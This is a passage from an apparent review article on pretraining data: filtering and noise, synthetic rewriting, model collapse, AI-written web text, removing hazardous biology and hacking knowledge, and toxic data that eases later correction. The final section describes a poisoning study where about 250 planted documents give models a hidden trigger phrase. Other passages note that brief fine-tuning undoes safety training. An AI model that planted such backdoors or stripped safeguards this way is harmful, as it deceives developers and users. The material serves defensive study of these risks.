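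Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk. The first was random strings built from 10,000 made-up words of three to eight letters. The second was extra web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the original sample. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. The random strings hurt the 330-million-parameter model much less, and the shuffled pages eventually helped it. After about 11 billion training tokens, every mixture with shuffled pages gave a lower loss than the original sample alone, except the one with eight times as much junk as real text, which was still improving when training ended.

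A shuffled page keeps some information because related words still occur together. A model trained on a page containing "France" and "Paris" can learn that they are connected, even without the original sentence. The shuffled pages made the model worse at predicting the first token of a document, because no earlier text shows whether the page is in order. Its predictions recover after a little of the text.

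### Why a large model can absorb noise

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle good and bad text with separate internal parts, while a small model has to use the same parts for both. They illustrate this with a linear model that predicts an output from an input. Its rank r is the number of independent patterns it can store. The training data mix several tasks, each with one pattern to learn, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap, so it is always possible to tell which task an input belongs to. The lowest error the model can reach is

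$$\text{error}=\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2+\text{noise}$$

where σ_j is the strength of the j-th strongest pattern and ρ is the number of patterns. A pattern is stronger if it has a larger effect on the output or comes up more often in the data. The noise is the part of the output that nobody could predict.

Suppose the data contains a junk pattern with a strength of 3 and a useful pattern with a strength of 2. A model with rank 1 can store only one of them. Storing the junk reduces the total error most, but leaves an error of 4, all on the useful task. Filtering out the junk therefore produces a better model. A model with rank 2 can store both patterns, so filtering out the junk doesn't improve it.

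This fits the experiments fairly well. Random strings, which are easy to tell apart from real text, did less damage to small models than shuffled pages did. But the mathematics assumes unlimited data and exact separation between tasks, and it explains why junk may stop hurting a large model, not why junk would help one. Any benefit in the experiments depends on useful information left in the rejected text, or on the junk preventing the model from overfitting.

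The argument also fails for text that looks like good text but is wrong. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will presumably learn it, however large it is. In a second model, Mohri and colleagues treat the probability of a right answer as the share of relevant training examples that give it. If that share is p, and a filter keeps a fraction t of the right examples and f of the wrong ones, the share afterwards is

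$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)f}$$

Filtering helps only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong examples than of the right ones. It also helps less when the share of right examples is already high. A filter that keeps half of the right examples and a quarter of the wrong ones raises that share from 50% to 67%, but from 92% to only 96%.

The estimate of p for real web text comes from a search of Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judged whether each page supported the right answer. Medical genetics averaged 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting ones, which gives the figure of 92%. World religions averaged 5.89 supporting pages and no contradicting ones. This suggests that outright errors are rare for academic facts, but the sample is small, and the result may not hold for subjects on which false claims are popular, such as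 alternative medicine.

### Does the filtered text just run out?

The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, so a training run of 10 billion tokens would repeat them about 700 times, far too often. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of equally filtered text, which is more than the RefinedWeb rules left and about seven times what the strictest filter kept from the sample. The unfiltered text and the looser filters still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

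So the result doesn't depend on a dataset of just 14 million tokens. Scarcity still matters, because even 100 million tokens are very few for a model with a billion parameters. In a sense, the experiment is about scarcity, since a filter always leaves less text, and having less text hurts performance more as compute grows. But the unfiltered text beat filtered text that the model had seen hundreds of times, which doesn't show that it would beat trillions of good tokens.

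To see how the crossing depends on scale, they increased the sample to 10 billion tokens and the models to 7 billion parameters, and compared unfiltered text only with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules. For the 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text caught up after roughly one pass on the 670-million-token sample, three on the 2-billion-token sample, and ten on the 10-billion-token sample. Catching up on a sample 15 times larger therefore took about 150 times as many training tokens. For the 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never caught up on the largest sample. Larger models needed far fewer passes.

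Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the whole 240-trillion-token pool in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, based on DeepSeek-V4, and the other assuming four passes over the pool. Both calculations gave a crossing near 10^30 FLOPs, but their agreement is less reassuring because they describe very different models. At 10^30 FLOPs, the first implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the pool, and the second implies about 170 trillion parameters.

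The projection also extends far beyond the data. The crossing for the 1-billion-parameter model on the largest sample took about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, less than a billionth of the projected figure. Each fitted line has at most five points, one for each model size, so a close fit isn't strong evidence. Some losses began to rise again after very many passes, and if that happens, unfiltered text might never catch up.

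For comparison, Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, citing xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The newest runs may well exceed that estimate, but 10^30 is 2,000 times as large. If pretraining compute grew fourfold a year from its 2025 level, the rate Kim and colleagues assume, it would reach 10^30 around 2031. DeepSeek-V4's run used about 10^25 FLOPs, counting the parameters it uses for each token, which is one hundred-thousandth of 10^30.

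These experiments used only dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Most of the largest open models, including DeepSeek-V4, use only some of their parameters for each token, and such models can be less stable in training. The experiments also didn't include post-training, so it is unclear whether a model trained on raw web text would make an equally good assistant. A small sample contains fewer duplicates than the full crawl. The pool also dates from before 2023, when the web had much less AI-written text.

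### Why other studies favour filtering

Studies that favour filtering mostly test models while good text is still plentiful, as it is for most developers today. Applying the RefinedWeb rules to the 240-trillion-token pool would leave about 31 trillion tokens, close to the 33 trillion that DeepSeek-V4 trained on, so a developer with a run of that size would hardly have to repeat a page. By contrast, in the smallest experiment by Mohri and colleagues, a run of 10 billion tokens repeated the RefinedWeb selection about 115 times.

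Larger compute budgets can favor a looser filter for reasons other than repetition. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. They trained more than 500 models on different selections of pages and used scaling laws to compare the selections. Models trained on the filtered pages needed only about a fifth as much compute to match the average accuracy on ten tests of models trained on the whole pool. The best share of the pool to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOPs to 30% at 10^23, even though no model had to repeat its data. The researchers think larger models benefit more from variety.

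If that trend continued, the best share would reach 100% at about 4 × 10^24 FLOPs, less than DeepSeek-V4 used. This is consistent with the figure of 10^30 because the two pools are different. The pool that Mizrahi and colleagues called unfiltered had already gone through the RefinedWeb rules, so keeping all of it would mean dropping only the classifier. The trend may also not hold, since even the figure of 30% is a projection from scaling laws based on models that used at most 6 × 10^21 FLOPs.

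Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with ordinary quality classifiers and didn't find it. The best share of the data to keep differed between runs, but showed no clear pattern once they allowed for random variation. They suspect that the other result comes from extrapolation. However, their models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, which may have been too small to show the effect.

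The choice of test explains some of the disagreement too. Mizrahi and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model trained on the top 10% of pages, as ranked by the DCLM classifier, averaged 64.8 on the ten tests, and the model trained on the whole pool averaged 63.3. The lead came entirely from four tests of academic knowledge and school science:

| Test | Whole pool | Top 10% |
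|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.6 | 63.1 |
| ARC, easier questions | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| ARC, harder questions | 47.7 | 50.7 |
| SciQ | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| Average of the other six | 59.7 | 59.5 |

On average, the classifier did not help on the other six tests, which cover trivia, common sense and passage completion. Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss, which gives no special weight to exam questions. Nait Saada and colleagues also found that strict filters can improve benchmark scores without improving loss. A developer who cares mostly about exam-style knowledge therefore has reason to keep a strict filter at larger compute budgets than one who wants a model that predicts all kinds of text well.

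Mohri and colleagues also gave every page the same weight in their experiments with raw web text, whether they trained on everything or only on what a filter kept. Many developers would instead use the filter's scores to decide how often to repeat each page, as in the mixtures that Liu and colleagues tested. Raw web text might need much more compute to beat a mixture like that than to beat a fixed filter.

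Text rewritten by a model could delay the crossing further by adding to the supply of good tokens. Mohri and colleagues also consider that junk may help mainly by preventing overfitting, in which case synthetic text might prevent it better and developers would never need the junk.

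## Rewriting text and training on model output

Developers who run short of good text can also use a language model to make more, which is called synthetic data. The model can rewrite an existing web page in clearer prose or as questions and answers, with most of the facts coming from the page. It can also write new text, such as a textbook chapter or a programming exercise, from little more than a topic. The facts then come from the model's parameters, so its mistakes and gaps go into the training data. In most experiments, both kinds of synthetic data worked better mixed with ordinary web text than alone, and rewriting has generally worked better than writing new text.

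### One page through a rewriting pipeline

*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a pipeline for pages that a strict filter would throw away. Suppose a blog post explains how to sharpen a kitchen knife, but the steps are out of order and half the post is about the blogger's holiday. It passes the RefinedWeb rules and isn't a duplicate. The DCLM classifier ranks it below the top 10% of pages, so the usual pipeline would delete it.

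Nguyen's group instead gives every page that passed the rules to Llama 3.3 70B. They prompt the model to work out the text's purpose, reason about the steps needed to achieve it, and then write a better version. For the knife post, the model would probably reorder the steps and cut the mention of the holiday. It might also add a sharpening angle the blogger never mentioned, since it can fill gaps from its own knowledge.

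A second classifier then scores the new version. It was trained on the same good examples as DCLM's classifier, but with random rewrites instead of random web pages as bad examples. This probably keeps it from scoring a page higher just because a model wrote it. The new version enters the training set only if it ranks in the top 10% of all rewrites. About 82% of the rewrites that passed came from pages the original filter would have discarded. The quality of the original mattered little, since the scores before and after rewriting had a correlation of only 0.18 in a sample of 10,000 pages.

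This kind of rewriting can change a page's content as well as its style. When the original was very short or just a list of products, the model tended to make up more of the new version. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this could add false statements to the training data, although their models did better on tests of factual accuracy after training on the rewrites.

### Phi and *Rephrasing the Web*

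Microsoft's phi models, which began with *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), made training on generated text popular. They were among the first to do well after training on a small amount of textbook-like material, which a model wrote from thousands of carefully chosen topics. Critics questioned whether the models' high benchmark scores reflected general ability, since a model trained on exercises may just be well practised at tests made of similar exercises. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), Phi-4's developers argued that generated text mainly helps reasoning in long training runs, where more web text adds little, but acknowledged that it can leave a model with a weaker grasp of facts.

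Newer results suggest the critics' worry was reasonable. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes adding questions generated from the training portions of public benchmarks to a 100-billion-token training run. The score on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, but the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose only from 64.8 to 66.6, and average mathematics scores barely changed. The developers kept the test questions out of the data, but such uneven gains probably reflect practice at particular kinds of question as well as new knowledge.

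For *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a model paraphrase real web pages in a few fixed styles, such as that of Wikipedia or a series of questions and answers, then trained on the originals and the paraphrases together. In a replication, *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024), models trained only on paraphrases of C4 scored below a model trained on C4 itself, by 1.8 points for the simplest style and 5.5 for the hardest. But the researchers didn't see the same need for original text in some of the other data they tested.

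### Controlled comparisons

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on web text, paraphrases, generated textbooks and mixtures of these. Paraphrases alone were no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But with larger training budgets, a mixture of one-third paraphrases and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of paraphrases was usually about 30%. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks did worse than web text. Ardalani and colleagues also found that mixtures beat either kind of text alone and the best ratio changes with scale.

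The saving is smaller once the computation for rewriting is included. Kang's group used a model with 7 billion parameters, which needs about 14 billion operations to read a token and as many to write one. Training a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 6 billion operations per token. If a third of the training text consists of paraphrases as long as their originals, rewriting and training together take about 15 billion operations per training token, 2.6 times as many as training alone. The saving then falls to roughly two- to fourfold, unless the developer reuses the paraphrases for other models or trains a larger model. Kang's group also used unfiltered web text as the baseline, so a good filter might have achieved part of the saving.

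Nguyen and colleagues set a higher bar by comparing their rewrites with DCLM's filtered text. These are the scores on the usual 22 tasks, out of 100, for models of three sizes:

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of web pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Top 10% of rewrites | 27.0 | 31.7 | – |
| Both, in equal amounts | 29.9 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Top 10% of a web pool twice as large | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

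For the 3-billion-parameter model, changing the mixture to 60% web pages and 40% rewrites raised the score to 37.5. The largest model's MMLU score rose from 32.6 to 44.7 with the equal mixture. Training only on the top web pages repeated each page about four times, so some of the gain could come from less repetition. The last row tests this by using the larger pool, which has as many distinct tokens as the mixture. At 7 billion parameters, the mixture still scored two points higher.

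Training on rewrites alone sometimes works as well as training on original text, or better. *RePro* (2025) trained a model to rewrite web pages faithfully. Training on only its best rewrites worked better than training on only the best original pages, and combining the two worked better still. *From Data to Device* describes rewriting 84 billion tokens of German pages that a classifier had rated as educationally weak. Models trained only on the rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on pages whose original ratings were higher.

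The format of rewritten text may matter more than the size of the model that writes it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten and half from highly rated FineWeb pages. Rewriting pages as mathematical word problems gave an average score of 15.3 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 14.8 for tables, 14.5 for lists of frequently asked questions, 14.3 for tutorials and 13.1 for Wikipedia-style paraphrases. Training on DCLM text alone gave 13.8.

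A 1-billion-parameter model did as well as one with 27 billion at writing the word problems. Kang and colleagues found gains up to a larger size. In their tests, an 8-billion-parameter model beat one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one. Using a small model greatly reduces computing time. Niklaus's group produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of GPU time, and estimated that the 400 billion tokens from Nguyen's pipeline took about 352,000 hours.

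Niklaus and colleagues also found that variety mattered more than following the prompt closely. Of the 1,000 word problems Qwen 3 wrote, all had the required problem and solution sections, but 115 began with identical text. SmolLM2, a small open model, gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, but its most common opening appeared just three times. Models trained on SmolLM2's output scored higher. SmolLM2 had also been trained to rewrite text during post-training, so variety may not be the only reason.

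Their results also fit the dispute over phi. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, by 18.7 points over DCLM, but lowered the score on HellaSwag from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data whose format resembles the tests. That resemblance may also explain why their best mixtures were 60% to 80% synthetic, compared with about 30% for Kang's. Kang's group measured loss on a broad range of ordinary text, where skill at exam questions helps less.

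### How much current models use

Synthetic text now makes up a large share of pretraining data for some open models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a 20-trillion-token mixture. A data company generated over 8 trillion of the mixture's tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a 22-trillion-token corpus with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

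The K2 team used both approaches and some in between. For one dataset of 3.2 trillion tokens, a program retrieved eight web documents related to a question, and a model used them to write a lesson plan, a legal memorandum or another kind of text. To keep 259 million programming tasks from looking alike, the team gave the model random combinations of an algorithm, a snippet of real code and settings such as difficulty. Even so, 73% of the tasks ended with "Good luck!", a phrase the team deleted.

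They didn't check most of the mathematics solutions or run the generated code. They argue that a solution with a wrong answer can contain thousands of tokens of useful steps, and that discarding it would reduce variety. This is plausible for isolated slips, but less so for errors that the model makes repeatedly, since repetition in the training data would make them look correct.

The K2 team credits its largest gains to new and varied data, most of it synthetic, but in both K2 and Trinity the effect of rewriting is hard to separate from everything else that went into the models. Nvidia made the closest thing to a direct comparison at a larger scale, training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens from each of three datasets. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives average scores of 60.1 for a dataset with rewritten text, 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. It names rewriting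 as one likely reason, because models learn a fact more reliably when they see it in several forms, but the datasets also differed in their filters.

More synthetic text isn't always better. The K2 team compared a mixture heavy in web text with one heavy in instructions and example answers. In trials with 1.5-billion-parameter models, the instruction-heavy mixture scored 40.5 and the web-heavy one 36.6. But scaling laws predicted that the web-heavy mixture would score higher in a 31-billion-parameter model, 57.4 to 55.1, so the team chose it. They didn't train a large model on the instruction-heavy mixture to check.

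### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline in quality and variety that can result when models are trained on earlier models' output over several generations. In the cycle that *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes, developers train a first model on real data, use it to generate new data, train the next model partly or wholly on that data, and repeat.

When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of a million, and a model learns the exact frequency of everything in its training data. If the model then generates a million documents, the fact appears once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all. A model trained only on those documents can't recover a missing fact. After ten generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared is 84%. For a fact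 that started in ten documents the chance is 18%, and for one that started in a hundred it is negligible. Real models may lose rare content faster, because they also tend to overproduce common wording.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this loss in 2024. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises their finding that indiscriminate training on model output makes the tails of the original distribution disappear. *SynthSentry* (2026) adds that fluency and factual accuracy can diverge in language models, so text that still reads well does not prove that a model has kept its knowledge.

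Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that the decline depends on throwing the real data away. They found that models can avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. A simple case shows why. Suppose each "model" is just an estimate of an average, and each new batch of data adds a random error with variance v. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and the variance after n generations is nv. If the batches accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, so it adds an error only 1/n as large. The total variance is then

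$$v\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v\approx 1.64\,v$$

After 100 generations, the variance is 100v with replacement but still below 1.64v with accumulation.

Fresh real data also helps. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models, which many image generators use, remained stable over repeated rounds of training when 90% of each round's data was fresh.

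Other researchers have argued that even a little synthetic data does harm. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 1% synthetic data was enough to cause collapse in a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Their own larger experiments support this only in part. Generated textbooks raised the loss roughly as the theory predicts, especially in short runs, but paraphrases did not, probably because a paraphrase carries over information from a real page, while a generated textbook depends on what the model has already learned. However, Kang's group tested only one generation of training on model output, so their results can't rule out a slow decline over many generations.

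### AI-written text in web crawls

Developers who never generate training text with a model still collect some AI-written text from the web. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on English pages from Common Crawl. In July 2026, 10% of a random sample of 10,000 pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third.

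The detector's mistakes can't explain the trend, because it flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 9.4% in early 2026. The share was 4.6% for .org pages and about 1% for .edu and .gov pages. The Pew Research Center notes that its samples probably underrepresent sites with paywalls or logins.

An earlier analysis found higher shares because it covered only recent articles. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports on the firm Graphite's analysis of 65,000 web addresses. AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, and the two have been roughly equal since.

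Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, so AI-written text adds to the human text in the archive instead of replacing it. This is closer to the case in which Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoid collapse. People also choose which AI-written pages to publish, which may remove some of the worst output. The risk of collapse is greater for a developer who needs recent pages, and quality filters may increase it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that quality classifiers tend to score a model's Wikipedia-style rewrites higher than the originals, so a strict filter could favour polished AI-written pages over plainer human ones.

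## Harmful text in pretraining data

A paper on how a virus spreads between mammals can be accurate, well written and good for a model's science scores, so a general quality filter would probably keep it. A developer may still want to leave it out, because a model trained on it could help someone make a weapon. In this case, the quality of a text depends on what a model learns to do from it. Developers can remove harmful text before pretraining, or keep it and correct the model's behaviour afterwards. Removal works well for specialised dangerous knowledge, but it may be the wrong choice for toxic language.

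### Removing text or correcting the model

Most correction happens in post-training, when developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests or avoid abusive language. Other methods intervene while the model is generating text, without changing its parameters. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) proposes a method that changes only the numerical form of the prompt, so it works on existing models. Correcting a model is usually easier than filtering its pretraining data, since a developer can revise the correction without repeating pretraining.

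The drawback is that the model keeps the underlying ability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that further pretraining on non-toxic text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that some prompts could still elicit it. Safety training has a similar weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can undo existing safeguards. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and change their parameters, and the developer can't recall the models or monitor their use.

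### Models that never read about biological threats

O'Brien's group tested the removal of text related to biological threats by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without that text. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM. The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

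The filter had two stages. Llama 3.3 70B extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the relevant subjects, and a program flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of them. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Because the classifier processed so few documents, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

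The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for both of their main filtered models they skipped the second filtering stage in pretraining and removed every flagged document. In midtraining, they removed all the flagged documents (9.36%) for one model and only those the classifier rejected (4.96%) for the other.

A model can score 46% on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder test in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on this harder test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but scores fell further with circuit breaking, a post-training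 method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Filtering didn't noticeably lower scores on unrelated subjects.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. This is probably because fine-tuning can revive knowledge that a model has only learned not to use, while a filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

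In absolute terms, this is still a modest defence. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, and anyone who can do that can probably continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good fine-tuning text would be harder to get than computing power, since making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. They don't know how hard it would be to collect text that is actually dangerous.

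Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the missing information. For 1,000 new questions, the researchers supplied a paper's abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Finding an answer in a passage takes general reading ability, which filtering leaves intact. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied text together. This is a serious weakness in models that can search the web, although a user could often find the same page without a model. It could also be useful, because a company that keeps its model's parameters private could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology while other users get a model without that information.

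The researchers also tried adding deliberately false biology text to midtraining. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions, perhaps because it made them better at guessing answers about biology.

These models were weak by current standards. O'Brien's group trained them only until the unfiltered model scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, and didn't train them to follow instructions.

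### Does removal still work at scale?

Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering pretraining data becomes more effective as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models this small would score too poorly on those subjects to show an effect.

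They compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens. In the second method, a classifier labels every token in the training text. The training program then ignores the model's predictions for the medical tokens, and in one version also hides those tokens from the model. This method keeps the rest of a page that mentions medicine only in passing, and it also catches short medical passages in documents on other subjects. Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages like these. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from scattered quotations in English pages.

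Rathi and Radford measured the effect by asking how much compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text as well as a model trained on filtered text. For the largest models, it needed about a thirtieth of the filtered model's compute when medical documents had been removed, and less than a seven-thousandth when medical tokens had been hidden. The gap was smaller for smaller models. General quality filters show the opposite trend, and can become unnecessary at very large compute budgets. Both trends may occur because a larger model learns more from any text, and therefore loses more when a developer removes all the text on a subject.

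A commercial model gives a less encouraging result. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing cyberattack-related material from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
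|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggest that the released model is still good at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

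Part of the explanation may be that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. Unless the company had also filtered K3's data, the new model started with everything K3 had learned about hacking. The bigger obstacle is probably that finding and exploiting a software flaw depends heavily on general programming skill. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Removing the text that teaches this skill would make the model much less useful, whereas facts about a particular virus come from relatively few documents.

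### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

Removing toxic language can even be counterproductive. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, which served as clean text. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data.

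More 4chan text generally made the pretrained models more toxic, but also easier to correct. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100 and comes from an automatic rating of the models' replies to two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much the correction damaged the model. In each cell, the clean model comes first:

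| Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
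| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Steering means shifting some of the model's internal activations away from toxicity while it writes. The explanation that Li and colleagues propose is based on how a model stores concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other,

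$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that developers can change the concept without affecting any other.

If a model's direction for toxicity lies at 30 degrees to its direction for informal speech, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.87 units away from informal speech. At 80 degrees, the side effect is only 0.17 units. In a tiny artificial model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced the entanglement. A model trained on very little toxic text may therefore have no direction that reduces toxicity without also affecting other concepts.

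The evidence from the 1-billion-parameter models is less direct. On average, simple classifiers recognised toxic text slightly better from the internal activations of the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than from those of the clean model. But the model trained on 4chan posts had more components from which classifiers could recognise toxic text very accurately, and steering uses those components.

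The benefit also depends on how one compares the models. At the same steering strength, the model trained with toxic data is always less toxic, but medium and strong steering damage it more than they damage the clean model. A fairer comparison is between the toxic-data model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering, because their losses are similar (2.85 and 2.88). The toxic-data model is then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3). The results for direct preference optimisation are more convincing, because toxicity fell sharply on both tests with almost no difference in loss.

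The method also requires the right amount of toxic text and a correction afterwards. With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that. Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own best share by experiment. A company that skipped the correction would release a more toxic model. It is unclear whether a much larger model, trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary web text, would need any extra toxic text to learn the concept.

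O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these results differ from their own because knowledge of biological threats consists of precise facts, while toxicity is a tendency. The facts appear in a small part of the data, and a model that never reads them can't easily reproduce them. But a model can be abusive without knowing anything in particular, and it may have to recognise abuse in order to avoid it. They support this partly with tests of another group's models, which were trained on data filtered for harmful text in general. Those models weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

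Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. For medicine, this counters the objection that removing knowledge could backfire because a model might need to understand a dangerous question to refuse it. The result fits the distinction between knowledge and tendencies, though that distinction remains a hypothesis, and hacking doesn't fit clearly into either category.

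### Does more good text dilute the bad?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed amount of text planted by an attacker has less effect as the training dataset grows. If harmful text did matter less in larger datasets, developers of the largest models could worry less about what their filters miss. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, a harmless hidden behaviour.

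About 250 planted documents were enough to affect models of every size, and 100 were too few. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Training the two smaller sizes on half or twice as much clean text also made little difference. A dataset can therefore be more than 99.999% clean and still contain enough planted text to affect a model.

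This is compatible with *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which large models tolerated a lot of random junk, because planted documents all teach a model the same thing and random junk teaches it nothing consistent. Ordinary text also rarely contradicts planted documents. Pages that give the right answer can counteract a false claim about a well-known fact, but if a phrase hardly ever occurs outside the planted documents, more clean text does little to correct what the model learns about it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution.

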